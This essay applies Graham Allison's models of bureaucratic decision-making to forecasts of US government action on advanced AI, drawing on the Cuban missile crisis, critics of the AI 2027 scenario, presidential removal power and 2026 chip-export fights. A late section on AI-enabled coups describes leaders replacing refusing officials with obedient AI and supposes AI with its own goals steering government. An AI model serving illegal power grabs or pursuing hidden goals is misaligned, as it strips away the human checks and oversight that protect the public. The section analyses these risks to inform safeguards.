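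Established channels determine who takes part in a government decision and which department carries it out. Weapons purchases, for example, go through the annual budget, while replies to embassies go through routine clearances between departments. A proposal to restrict an AI model could go through Commerce as an export rule or through the Pentagon as a contract term, and different officials would have the advantage in each case.

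This process may produce a victory for one side, a mistake, or a compromise that nobody proposed. Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon under President Lyndon Johnson, later described one such compromise. In 1967 the military chiefs wanted a large missile-defence system against the Soviet Union, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted none. Johnson approved a small system, which McNamara presented to the public as protection against China. An analyst who explained the system as the best answer to a Chinese threat would have missed most of the reasons Johnson approved it.

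Allison explains the choice of the blockade in a similar way. McNamara, whom President Kennedy trusted and whose department would carry out any attack, argued firmly for a blockade. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, came to support them. The president also noticed that the other side included the military chiefs and others he was less comfortable with. The Air Force's estimate made the air strike look worse than it was. Allison thinks the president might have ordered the strike if any one of these factors had been missing.

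He adds that if the missiles had appeared in April 1961, an air strike would most probably have followed. Robert Kennedy and Sorensen did not yet take part in national-security decisions, and the military chiefs had more influence, much of which they lost when a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs that month. American goals and military strength were much the same in both years, so an analyst using Model I would have predicted the same response in both. This is a guess about something that never happened, but it illustrates how much the two models' predictions can differ.

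Predicting with Model III requires knowing who the players are, what each wants, how much power each has over the issue, which channel the issue will go through, and what deadline will force a decision. Allison concedes that such information is rare even years after a decision. Documents leave out most of the bargaining, and each participant knows only part of the story. Prediction is harder still for a forecaster writing about 2029, who does not know who will hold the relevant jobs.

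### How far a job predicts an opinion

Forecasters could work around that problem if they could infer officials' opinions from their jobs, as the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" suggests. Allison's example is a late-1940s dispute over the B-36, a long-range Air Force bomber. Predictably, an admiral testified that the plane was a bad gamble, while the Air Force secretary praised its ability to destroy distant targets.

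Halperin developed the point in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), arguing that career officials tend to equate the health of their organization with the security of the country. Above all, they defend the organization's "essence", the missions its dominant group considers central. Air Force pilots, for instance, will fight harder for bombers than for transport planes. Halperin acknowledged that political appointees, who expect to leave within a few years, feel less bound to a department than career officials do, and that nearly all officials share some basic beliefs about national security.

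The missile crisis provides a small test of whether advisers' jobs predict their positions. The table compares the positions Allison reports with a rough judgement of what each job alone would suggest.

| Adviser | Job | Position | What the job suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Heads of the armed services | Attack Cuba | Force |
| Adlai Stevenson | Ambassador to the United Nations | Negotiate, offering to give up bases | Diplomacy |
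| Robert McNamara | Secretary of Defense | Do nothing at first, then blockade | Force |
| Dean Rusk | Secretary of State | Air strike | Diplomacy |
| John McCone | CIA director | Air strike at once | Nothing clear |
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | Diplomacy at first | Nothing clear |
| Robert Kennedy | Attorney general | Blockade | Nothing clear |
| Theodore Sorensen | President's counsel | Blockade | Nothing clear |

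The rule works for the Joint Chiefs and Stevenson, fails for McNamara and Rusk, and gives no useful prediction for the other four. This is consistent with Allison's view. He claims the rule is highly reliable only on matters such as budgets and purchases, and says that personality, past commitments and friendships also shape officials' views. McNamara was thinking mainly about nuclear war, and Robert Kennedy did not want his brother to be remembered for a surprise attack.

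For AI, this suggests that officials' jobs will be a good guide to their positions on who tests models, who gets the money and whose contracts come first, but a poorer guide to whether they want to stop AI development because it might kill everyone. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* does not split along departmental lines, so it is more realistic than it first appears.

### What later records changed

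Allison relied on memoirs, press reports, congressional hearings and interviews. Much better evidence has since become available, including Kennedy's secret recordings of the ExCom's meetings and some Soviet archives. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reviews what historians have learned from it. Early accounts by Kennedy's aides described brilliant crisis management, but recent ones describe a dangerous draw that depended heavily on luck and a last-minute compromise.

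Some of the corrections have little bearing on how Washington works. Allison's 1971 book suggested that Khrushchev had sent the missiles mainly to gain leverage over Berlin. Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis, and historians have largely dropped that explanation. They now stress his wish to reduce the American lead in nuclear missiles and to protect Cuba from invasion.

A more important correction concerns the Jupiters, American missiles in Turkey. Allison wrote that Kennedy had ordered their withdrawal before the crisis. If so, their presence in October 1962 would be a striking case of departments ignoring a president. But Morgan reports that in 1961 Kennedy agreed with his departments that a withdrawal might look weak, and let construction of the launch sites continue. Allison also describes Kennedy rejecting Stevenson's proposal to trade the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba.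 A week later Kennedy secretly promised to remove the Jupiters, without telling most of the ExCom. That part of the settlement looks more like a president acting with a few confidants than bargaining among departments.

Historians have also revised the most famous moment of the crisis. On 24 October Soviet ships were reported to have stopped short of the blockade, and Rusk remarked that the two sides had been "eyeball to eyeball" and the other side had blinked. Allison repeats the story. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, the journalist Michael Dobbs plotted the ships' positions and found that those carrying missiles were already on their way home and at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship. This supports Model II in one respect, because Kennedy's advisers could know only what their organizations had told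 them and so were reacting to an outdated picture.

Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow revised *Essence of Decision* (1999) in light of the new evidence and kept all three models, renaming Model II the organizational behaviour model. The historian Barton Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2000) acknowledged the first edition's influence but concluded that the new one neither explained the crisis nor solved some of the original's conceptual problems. The blockade line and the Jupiters are some of Allison's weakest evidence that departments defy presidents, but the idea that routines and bargaining shape policy does not depend on this one crisis.

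### Critics of the AI scenarios

Friedman comes closest to applying Allison's argument to AI, though he does not mention Allison. His essay on *AI 2040* objects that in Plan A an alarmed president quickly reorganizes the AI industry and commits the country to a decade of international inspections. "But the United States is not a unitary executive machine," he writes. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts rule on property rights, agencies have overlapping powers, states influence energy and construction, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. Winning an election also does not give a president an organization that can carry out the reorganization and inspections.

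Friedman adds that governments are good at particular tasks and do not become generally competent when they are frightened enough. China can direct companies and allocate land and power but is poorly suited to independent audits. The United States has strong courts and private expertise but is less able to direct industry. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths as well as its own.

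He also cites the AI Futures Project's own assessment that many of the systems needed to verify a deal do not exist yet, and that core work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. A president who wanted a verified slowdown in 2029 could then be in the tsar's position, forced to choose between a drastic measure and none because nobody had prepared anything in between.

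Friedman accepts that Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and notes that it gives its own scenario only a small chance of happening. This weakens the objection that Washington would be unlikely to choose Plan A, but not the objection that Washington could not carry it out, because a recommendation is useful only if somebody can follow it. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and laws that could survive a change of president. The AI Futures Project moved some way towards this in August 2026, when it proposed beginning with domestic regulation.

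*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it cannot be defended in the same way. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticizes it in detail in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities in February 2027. The researcher finds this plausible for the Pentagon but not for Trump. He also expects many officials to know about the most advanced AI without knowing who else knows, which would make it hard for them to act together. He thinks a White House attempt to merge the AI companies would take time, and that employees' loyalty to their own companies would be a major obstacle.

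He also calls Trump "wildly unpredictable" and thinks the president in *AI 2027*, who defers to advisers, is too sane. This is not an argument against a single decision-maker, since one person with full control of the government could be just as unpredictable. To address it, a forecaster would have to spread the odds over more of the president's possible actions, because modelling the departments would not help.

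In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) criticizes both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's essay, and argues that the real security challenges of AI have more to do with "normal organizations and politics" than with superintelligence. His examples include officials who expect too much of automation and armed forces that become bafflingly complex to accommodate AI. This argument is in the spirit of Model II, but Lindsay does not discuss who would make decisions in Washington. His main objection, that the chance of human-level AI in all areas is near zero, is not about government.

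### Accuracy, prediction and advice

Critics of the single decision-maker model could mean that it describes the government inaccurately, makes wrong predictions, or leads to bad advice. The evidence that it is inaccurate is overwhelming, and even people who use Model I rarely believe it literally describes Washington. Allison himself calls it a productive shorthand for many purposes. But an inaccurate model can still lead to correct predictions and good advice.

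Whether the predictions go wrong depends partly on how much officials disagree. In the invented example of racing or pausing, pausing was the better choice if the chance of losing control of the AI was above about 38%. Suppose the president and the heads of Commerce and the Pentagon put that chance at 5%, 10% and 20%. All three want to race, so a forecaster who treats them as one person gets their choice right. The forecaster would need to know who decides only if their estimates fell on both sides of the threshold. Even if top officials agree, the government may not act promptly, because the organizations below them might have no routine for carrying out the decision.

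How well a single-actor model works also depends on how specific the question is. Allison thinks all three of his models fit the broad expectation that the United States would react strongly to missiles in Cuba. Their explanations differ on why it chose a blockade over an air strike, and why it did so that week. Likewise, a single-actor model might be good enough to forecast whether Washington will regulate AI more strictly by 2035, but it is much less suited to forecasting whether the president will merge six companies' computing power within a month. Many decisions in *AI 2027* are as specific as that merger.

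MIRI's critic rejects *AI 2027*'s picture of a single decision-maker and expects a more confused government, but he still thinks humans will most likely lose control in 2028, only slightly later than in the scenario. He thinks the confusion makes it less likely that anyone will stop the race, so a government that cannot act may produce the same outcome as one that decides not to.

A more accurate picture also does not guarantee better predictions. In 1968 Allison used the three models to consider when North Vietnam would surrender. Under Model I, it would surrender once the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits. Under Model II, it would take longer, because its army would underestimate the losses. Under Model III, it would surrender after power in Hanoi shifted to officials who already thought the war was hopeless. North Vietnam never surrendered, and it won the war in 1975, two years after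 American troops left. Knowing that Hanoi had factions did not help much without knowing what those factions wanted. Allison explained his successes, such as Pearl Harbor, after the event, so they do not show how often Model II predicts better than Model I.

The same war shows how the single-actor picture can produce bad advice. If a government is one rational agent, bombing it makes fighting on more damaging and should make surrender more likely. Allison warned that bombing could also have the opposite effect, depending on which officials in Hanoi it strengthened. Similarly, an American threat to sabotage Chinese data centres might frighten Beijing into a deal, or it might help the Chinese officials who want to race.

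Yet advice can be sound even if the people giving it overestimate how smoothly the government works. Lifland put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B and 25% under Plan D. Suppose he overlooked a probability *q* that departments would bungle Plan A so badly that the result was no better than Plan D. Plan A's chance of success would then be 72 − 47*q* percent. Even if the government carried out Plan B perfectly, Plan A would remain the better choice until *q* reached about 47%. On these figures, Friedman's criticism would make Plan A the wrong choice only if he could show that such bungling was about as likely as not.

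Treating the government as a single actor is especially harmful to advice about whom to persuade. A campaigner who sees Washington this way will try to alarm the president and may neglect the officials who write export rules, hire inspectors or draft budgets. If the campaigner convinces the president in 2029 but nobody has trained any inspectors, there will still be no verified slowdown in AI development.

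## The case for treating the president as the decision-maker

A campaigner who concentrates on alarming the president may still be right to do so, because the president appoints and can dismiss the people who oversee export rules, inspectors and budgets. Defenders of a president-centred picture need to claim only that the president settles the disputes the president cares about and that officials then follow orders, not that everyone in Washington agrees. If both claims hold, a forecaster can keep using Model I and replace the nation's goals and beliefs with the president's. In the invented example of racing or pausing, only the president's estimate of the danger would matter.

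### Choosing the players and setting the rules

The political scientist Stephen Krasner made this case in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972), published the year after Allison's book. He objected that Allison treated as fixed several things that presidents control. The president picks most of the important players, usually people with similar values, and can fire those who keep disagreeing. The president also decides whose advice to hear. Robert Kennedy had a role in the missile crisis because his brother relied on him, not because his job as attorney general entitled him to one. Even a department's interests depend on the president, who can cut its budget, give its tasks to another agency or hurt its morale by ignoring it, as Nixon did to the State Department during his opening to China.

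Krasner accepts that departments sometimes make policy on their own, and even work against each other, but he thinks this happens only where the president is not paying attention. Because presidents pay attention to what they value, he argues, the departments' freedom reflects the president's priorities. He adds that departmental routines cannot explain abrupt changes, such as Nixon's visit to China.

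Krasner also argues that the most important decision in the missile crisis was to reject both inaction and diplomacy, and that Kennedy made it himself. A different president might have tolerated the missiles, since they did not dramatically change the strategic balance. Krasner attributes only five of the ten days of delay before the U-2 flight to the quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA, and the rest to engine failure and bad weather. When a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October, Kennedy overrode the ExCom's decision to bomb an anti-aircraft site.

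Krasner found Allison more convincing on how officials carry out orders than on the choice of policy. Kennedy spent nearly all his time on the Cuban missile crisis, yet the Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before he and his advisers knew it had made contact with Soviet vessels. A forecaster who agreed with Krasner would trust a president's decision to pause AI development but still doubt that the pause would go as ordered.

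Krasner's argument about attention is hard to test, because whenever a department gets its way, he can reply that the president did not care enough. A test would have to measure the president's attention separately from the outcome. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, cite a 1975 study by Kohl that came close. Kohl compared several models of how presidents and subordinates interact, and found that bureaucratic politics flourished mainly when the president and top aides paid little attention or had no clear preferences. This supports Krasner, but a president who cares equally about AI, a war and an election does not have time to follow all three in detail.

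Robert Art, another political scientist, made a simpler argument in 1973. If advisers agree, they have nothing to bargain over. Advisers were unanimous about using force in Korea and the Dominican Republic, and only one or two had doubts over Cuba and Vietnam. If advisers disagree, the president can choose freely, because each option already has a supporter. Either way, the president decides. But a president who goes along with unanimous advisers may be following them, so unanimity does not show who is in charge. Art also made an exception for "bread and butter issues" such as budgets, where he expected officials to get their way if neither the president nor key members of Congress took much interest. Which office tests AI models could easily be one of these issues.

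Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would bargain with people he can fire, and find two possible reasons. Subordinates may have allies outside the executive branch, especially in Congress, who can make trouble for the president. They may also know more than the president about whether a problem exists, what to do about it, or whether anyone has carried out an order.

The second reason applies to AI because no president can judge alone whether a model is dangerous. Bendor and Hammond think a president can narrow this gap in knowledge by paying close attention and using many sources. They also point out that an official who exploits the president's ignorance has to do so quietly, because open bargaining would reveal that something was wrong. A cabinet that seems to agree with the president may therefore have limited what the president hears.

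### Faults in Allison's models

Bendor and Hammond's main complaint is about the logic of Allison's Model I. They think he gave the model too little chance to succeed, because his version largely ignores how an opponent will respond. Suppose Moscow wants to install missiles in Cuba only if Washington is not watching closely, and Washington wants to watch closely only if Moscow is installing missiles. If each side settles on a definite choice, one of them will want to change it. The only stable arrangement is for both to choose partly at random, so that neither can predict what the other will do.

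Two perfectly unified, rational governments could therefore still surprise each other. The inspections in *AI 2040* would create a similar contest, over hidden data centres instead of missiles. A surprise under such a deal would not by itself show that either government was divided.

Bendor and Hammond also dispute Model II's claim that simple routines produce predictable behaviour. One of their examples is a rule in which each value depends only on the one before it:

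next value = 3.7 × current value × (1 − current value)

Starting from 0.4, the rule gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the values never settle. Bendor and Hammond use the rule to show that an observer can know an organization's routines and still fail to predict what it will do. They don't claim that any agency works this way. The example weakens Allison's advice to expect tomorrow to look like today, but it does little to support treating the president as the decision-maker, since orders that pass through such an organization could have unexpected results.

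They give routines more credit than Allison does. Kennedy could not have blockaded Cuba within days if the Navy had needed to invent every procedure. Organizations can also be more reliable than their parts. The Navy had several teams work independently on a key component of the Polaris missile. If each of four teams has a 50% chance of finishing on time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. A president who wanted a new way to find hidden AI chips could use the same method, which partly answers Friedman's worry that the tools for verifying a deal don't exist yet.

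Model III has the opposite fault from Model I. It includes so many influences, from legal authority to personality, that Bendor and Hammond call it "an analytical kitchen sink". It can explain almost any outcome afterwards but predicts very little. They also doubt that it fits the missile crisis. The ExCom's members may have shared the same goals and disagreed only about how to achieve them, and Allison gives no evidence that Kennedy preferred another option and accepted the blockade as a compromise.

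These criticisms do not show that a president-centred model predicts better. Bendor and Hammond would replace Model III with a simpler theory of how authority, expertise and outside support affect officials' influence.

### A test on the Navy's budget

In *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?*, Edward Rhodes (1994) looked for bureaucratic politics in the US Navy, where it should have been easy to find. Naval officers belong to rival communities of aviators, submariners and surface sailors. The Navy's top officer, the chief of naval operations, has great influence over what it buys, and insiders have often said that chiefs favour their own community.

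Rhodes examined three kinds of data: the share of the procurement budget spent on aircraft in the fiscal years 1956–88, the tonnage of each type of ship ordered in 1953–88, and yearly changes in the make-up of the fleet in 1950–86. For the budget he estimated an equation of this form:

aircraft share = *a* + *b*₁ × aviator + *b*₂ × submariner + *b*₃ × war + *b*₄ × year

"Aviator" equals 1 in years when the chief was an aviator and 0 otherwise, and "submariner" and "war" are coded the same way. If aviators favoured aircraft, *b*₁ would be clearly above zero. Rhodes found no statistically significant effect. The only significant result in that regression was a gradual decline in the aircraft share over time. The Navy also did not build significantly more submarines under submariners. Rhodes concluded that knowing officials' interests and power did not let him predict what the Navy would buy.

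Much of the evidence for bureaucratic politics comes from participants' own accounts, such as memoirs, which can be unreliable. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer, claimed to have corrected his predecessors' bias towards aviation, but the budget figures do not support this. Aircraft received an average of 34.5% of the procurement budget under Zumwalt and 35.5% under his three predecessors, a difference that could easily be chance. Under his immediate predecessor, the share was only 31.6%.

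The test covers only 33 budgets, and no submariner led the Navy between December 1947 and 1982, so the estimates for submariners depend on a few years in the 1980s. Civilian leaders also considered officers' communities when choosing a chief, and picked Zumwalt partly because he was not an aviator. If they used appointments to keep the communities in balance, a simple comparison of chiefs could miss the rivalry.

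Rhodes's result does not show that presidents decided the makeup of the fleet, either. He found no sign in President Johnson's papers that Johnson ever considered what the Navy as a whole should look like. Rhodes argues that shared ideas about sea power explain the fleet better than anyone's interests do. In AI, a widely shared belief that America must stay ahead of China could similarly predict policy better than the president's opinions or the departments' rivalries do.

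Monten and Bennett (2010), in *Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War*, found that presidents have the most power in crises, on the most important issues, and when setting the agenda or choosing among options. They also found that bureaucratic politics best explains how officials draw up the options and how mid-level career staff behave. Both findings fit the memo on nationalizing OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, where the president makes the choice, but only among the options the staffer wrote down.

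### Acting before Congress can respond

Presidents can often avoid bargaining with Congress by acting first. In *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, Moe and Howell (1999) argue that the Constitution helps presidents do this by granting "the executive Power" without defining exactly what it includes. A president can interpret the phrase broadly and issue an order, leaving Congress and the courts to decide whether to respond. Franklin Roosevelt used an order to intern Japanese Americans, and Harry Truman used one to desegregate the armed forces.

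Moe and Howell use a simple model to show how much this power matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI policy runs from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (very strict regulation). Policy is now at 2, the median member of Congress wants 4, and the president wants 10. If only Congress can change policy, it passes a law at 4, which the president accepts as an improvement.

If the president can also act alone, the result depends on the member of Congress whose vote decides whether a veto survives. Suppose that member wants 7. The president can issue an order at 7 and veto any bill that would weaken it, and enough members will uphold the veto. If the president issued an order at 10, two-thirds of Congress would vote to weaken it. By acting first, the president can therefore move policy from 4 to 7.

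In practice Congress is even weaker than in this model. Its members care more about their constituents than about the power of Congress, and a bill must get through committees and both houses, but the president only needs to stop it at one stage. Congress had overridden only about 7% of vetoes by the time Moe and Howell wrote. They add that reversing a president's action could take years, and that he might still get much of what he wanted in the meantime. A reversal that late would hardly matter in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where the outcome depends on a few months.

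The main reply is that presidents do not write executive orders alone. Rudalevige (2021), in *By Executive Order*, examined more than 500 orders from the 1930s onwards and more than 200 that presidents never issued. He found that presidents had to consult and compromise with the bureaucracy, which could delay or block orders by resisting them. Pennington, in *Administration Administration*, takes this to mean that agencies are responsible for most of what appears to be presidential action. According to the law blog *Notice & Comment*, the legal scholar Tara Grove heard a similar account from White House officials who had served in four administrations.

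Rudalevige's evidence shows that departments take part in making orders, but not that they have power over the outcome. A department might draft an order because the president asked for it, and some abandoned orders may have been ideas that no president cared about. But his findings do show a gap in Moe and Howell's model, which assumes that policy changes as soon as the president acts. If the president orders regulation at level 7 and the departments enforce it at level 5, the president has gained much less than the model implies.

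### The power to dismiss officials

Krasner's argument depends heavily on the president's power to fire officials, which the Supreme Court has expanded. Congress had long created commissions whose members a president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In 1935 the Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

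According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, and that the FTC uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The majority concluded that the president must be able to remove the FTC's commissioners at will. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not specifically address removal, and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

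Dozens of commissions have similar protections, which are now in doubt. One is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose decisions affect the electricity supply of data centres. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding its governors' job protections in a case decided the same day. It also said the administration had failed to let the governor Trump fired argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

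The sequence of events supports Moe and Howell. Trump dismissed dozens of commissioners while the 1935 precedent was still in force. A lower court ordered one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, reinstated, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold and then changed the law.

The ruling has a limited effect on AI policy because the president could already fire the secretaries of Commerce, Defense and the Treasury, who hold the strongest powers over AI companies. The Court did not decide whether a president can directly fire lower officials appointed by department heads, and its reasoning leaves the job protections of ordinary civil servants uncertain. Many of the people who would write AI rules or inspect data centres belong to these two groups, so the president's power to remove them is unsettled.

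Presidents had considerable control even before the ruling. Elena Kagan (2001), a law professor who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, wrote that "We live today in an era of presidential administration." She claimed that the president had more influence over agencies than other institutions did, but not complete control. Kagan, a Supreme Court justice by 2026, joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

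Dismissing officials also gives the president only limited control. The president can fire an official who refuses to inspect a data centre, but may not have a replacement who knows how to do it. Congress could also set a minimum number of members for a commission to act, and the Senate could then keep the commission below that number by refusing to confirm the president's nominees.

### Why scenario writers simplify

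*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* add reasons specific to AI, including secrecy. In *AI 2027*, so few officials know what the most advanced AI can do that the president has far fewer people to bargain with than in an ordinary policy dispute. But most of those officials work outside the White House, and Kennedy's ExCom, which was even smaller, argued for days during the Cuban missile crisis. Secrecy also gives the few who know an advantage over a president who has to rely on them.

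The president also has more influence when decisions must be made quickly, because he can act without waiting for clearance. But Krasner noticed that a president in a hurry may have to accept options that could be improved with more time, like Kennedy's first air-strike plan. In a fast AI crisis, the president might make more of the decisions but have worse plans to choose from.

Another reason is that the executive branch can move against an AI company sooner than Congress or the courts can. This supports giving the executive branch a leading part in a story, but not treating the whole branch as the president, since department heads hold many of the relevant powers.

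A writer also has to choose one course of events. Suppose a story contains six presidential orders, each with an independent 80% chance of working as intended. The most likely course is that all six work, which has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. Each of the six courses in which exactly one order fails has a probability of less than 7%. A writer who wants the most likely story should therefore let every order succeed, even though there is a 74% chance that at least one fails.

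Even the most plausible single story can mislead readers about how well government works. *AI 2027* has two endings, which diverge on how a committee votes rather than on whether anyone carries out its decision. A third ending, in which the committee votes to slow down but the order fails, would have tested the president-centred picture more directly.

### AI in place of officials who can refuse

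AI could make the president-centred picture more accurate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They note that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. They consider AI systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. If such systems replaced human staff and were loyal only to the leader, the leader would no longer need those people's cooperation.

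A leader could gain a great deal of power by replacing only some officials with obedient AI. Suppose an illegal order needs 20 officials to cooperate, each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The order succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If completely obedient AI takes over 15 of the jobs, the probability rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This calculation probably overstates human resistance, because a president can often replace someone who refuses.

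This would make the government a single actor only if it let AI do work that officials now do, including work that the law assigns to a named person, and only if the AI obeyed the president in particular. If Commerce and the Pentagon each had AI that was loyal to their own secretary, the two departments could carry on their disputes faster and with better arguments. AI that refused illegal orders would preserve some of the resistance that human officials now provide, although a single model used in all 15 jobs would probably refuse in all of them or in none.

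A leader who replaces human staff with AI also becomes dependent on it. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. If the AI had its own goals, the government might act as a single actor but pursue those goals instead of the president's.

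Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse of AI, checks for hidden loyalties, more oversight, and several independent suppliers for critical government systems. These measures would keep the government divided, so a forecaster cannot assume that better AI will give the president more control. That depends on how the government buys and governs the AI. Even with AI staff, the courts, Congress and the states would limit the president from outside the executive branch.

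Even if the argument about loyal AI is right, it supports treating the president as the decision-maker mainly in the later parts of a scenario like *AI 2027*. It offers little support for doing so when modeling the decisions that humans make before then.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that presidents are powerful and that departments have interests of their own. They disagree on four questions that affect AI forecasts.

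1. Does the president settle disputes, and do officials then obey? Krasner expects the president to prevail on any issue that gets enough presidential attention. Allison expects departments to shape both the options and the results. The useful cases are those in which a president took a clear position and a department wanted something else.

2. Does alarm about AI make agencies work together? Art's examples suggest that officials who see the same threat may agree on what to do. Friedman doubts that fear makes a government more competent, and frightened agencies may also compete for control of the response. For a forecast, it matters whether agencies pool their information and staff after a shock, as well as whether their leaders all call it serious.

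3. Can courts, Congress and the states stop the executive in time? Moe and Howell think a president who acts first will usually win, because opponents are slow and divided. Critics of the scenarios reply that money, property rights and treaties need the cooperation of people whom the president cannot fire. A court that blocks an order after two years may have great legal importance and no effect on a race that ends in six months.

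4. Would a more realistic government change the forecast? It would if the departments changed what the government does, when it acts, or how likely the policy is to work. If Washington would race under either model, and just as fast, a forecaster loses little by leaving the departments out.

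## Whether the president settles disputes and gets orders carried out

Two cases in 2026 tested Krasner's claim that presidents prevail on any issue that gets enough of their attention. In one, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries fought over Chinese companies' access to chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker. In the other, the Pentagon banned Anthropic's AI models, but the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, kept using one.

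### How a policy gets cleared

Before the White House issues an order on AI, it usually sends a draft to every department that would have to carry it out. The departments comment, object or give their consent, called "clearance". Through this *interagency process*, departments agree on a common policy or block one. Each department is a possible *veto point*, where someone can stop or delay a decision.

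Dean Ball was the main author of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which made more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. He described how it was written in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a few weeks after leaving the White House science office, OSTP. By late April 2025 he had a draft that was about three-quarters the same as the final version. He then spent two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it.

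Ball designed the process to limit interference. He sent each agency only the groups of recommendations that concerned it, so 20 to 40 small clearances ran at the same time. The rest of the White House saw the whole plan about a month before publication, but the agencies saw it only at the last minute. He also used AI to simulate agencies' objections before hearing the real ones.

Ball's main advantage was that he "held the pen", meaning he kept the draft and decided whose changes went in. If two agencies wanted opposite wording, he chose between them. OSTP can only advise, so controlling the draft gave him influence that his office otherwise lacked.

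The Action Plan was easier to clear than a binding order because it only recommended actions to agencies, but getting them to carry out those actions was harder. Ball recommended setting deadlines, holding events at which the president would speak, and calling the White House chief of staff if an agency still refused. "If the White House cares, it'll get done," he said. This is Krasner's argument made by an insider, and it has the same limit. Ball also said that the chief of staff looks only about ten days ahead, so the White House can't give all 90 recommendations its attention at once.

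Ball remembered almost no turf wars. The personnel office had asked job candidates to predict Trump's position on issues he had never discussed with them, the kind of selection Krasner thought would keep a government united. But Ball worked in the administration for only a few months, at the start of the term. He wondered whether that explained the harmony, and he expected officials to settle into "choke points" as the term went on. He also noted that the Trump White House mostly let agencies write their own rules, including Commerce's export rules, while Biden's staff had been heavily involved in writing them.

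### Chip sales to China in 2025

By then, policy on selling AI chips to China had already changed direction. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes several reversals. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling one of the last AI chips it could still offer in China. In July Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue.

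Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip. Commerce carried this out on 13 January 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The bureau, Commerce's export-control office, had a policy of refusing such licences by default, but now promised to consider each application on its merits.

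Commerce had created another opening in May 2025, when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Officials clashed over a replacement, and meanwhile some American companies concluded that they could sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating outside China. Commerce closed this opening on 31 May 2026 with guidance described in NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Quartz (2026) reported that an unsigned paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" had been circulating in Washington.

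A single president who changed his mind could explain the April ban, the July reversal and the H200 decision. The opening of May 2025, which let Chinese firms get advanced chips abroad, is harder to explain that way. Nobody seems to have decided to allow this. It happened because one rule was dropped before officials had agreed on the next.

### Bessent, Lutnick and the entity list

Cabinet secretaries led both sides of the later dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's camp wanted to cut China off from advanced American technology, according to Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that new restrictions would start a trade war. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, add that Huang had largely persuaded both Lutnick and Trump that selling China less powerful chips would keep it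 dependent on the United States.

The officials' jobs don't explain these positions well. A Treasury secretary has to worry about markets, and the US trade representative, who sided with Bessent, negotiates with Beijing, so both had reasons to avoid provoking China. Lutnick's job fits his view better, because Commerce promotes American exports as well as controlling them. The two secretaries were also personal rivals. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*, a Washington Post article by Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026), reports that both had lobbied Trump for the Treasury job before he took office.

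They fought mainly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Bessent wanted it on the "entity list", a blacklist of companies that American firms can supply only with a licence.

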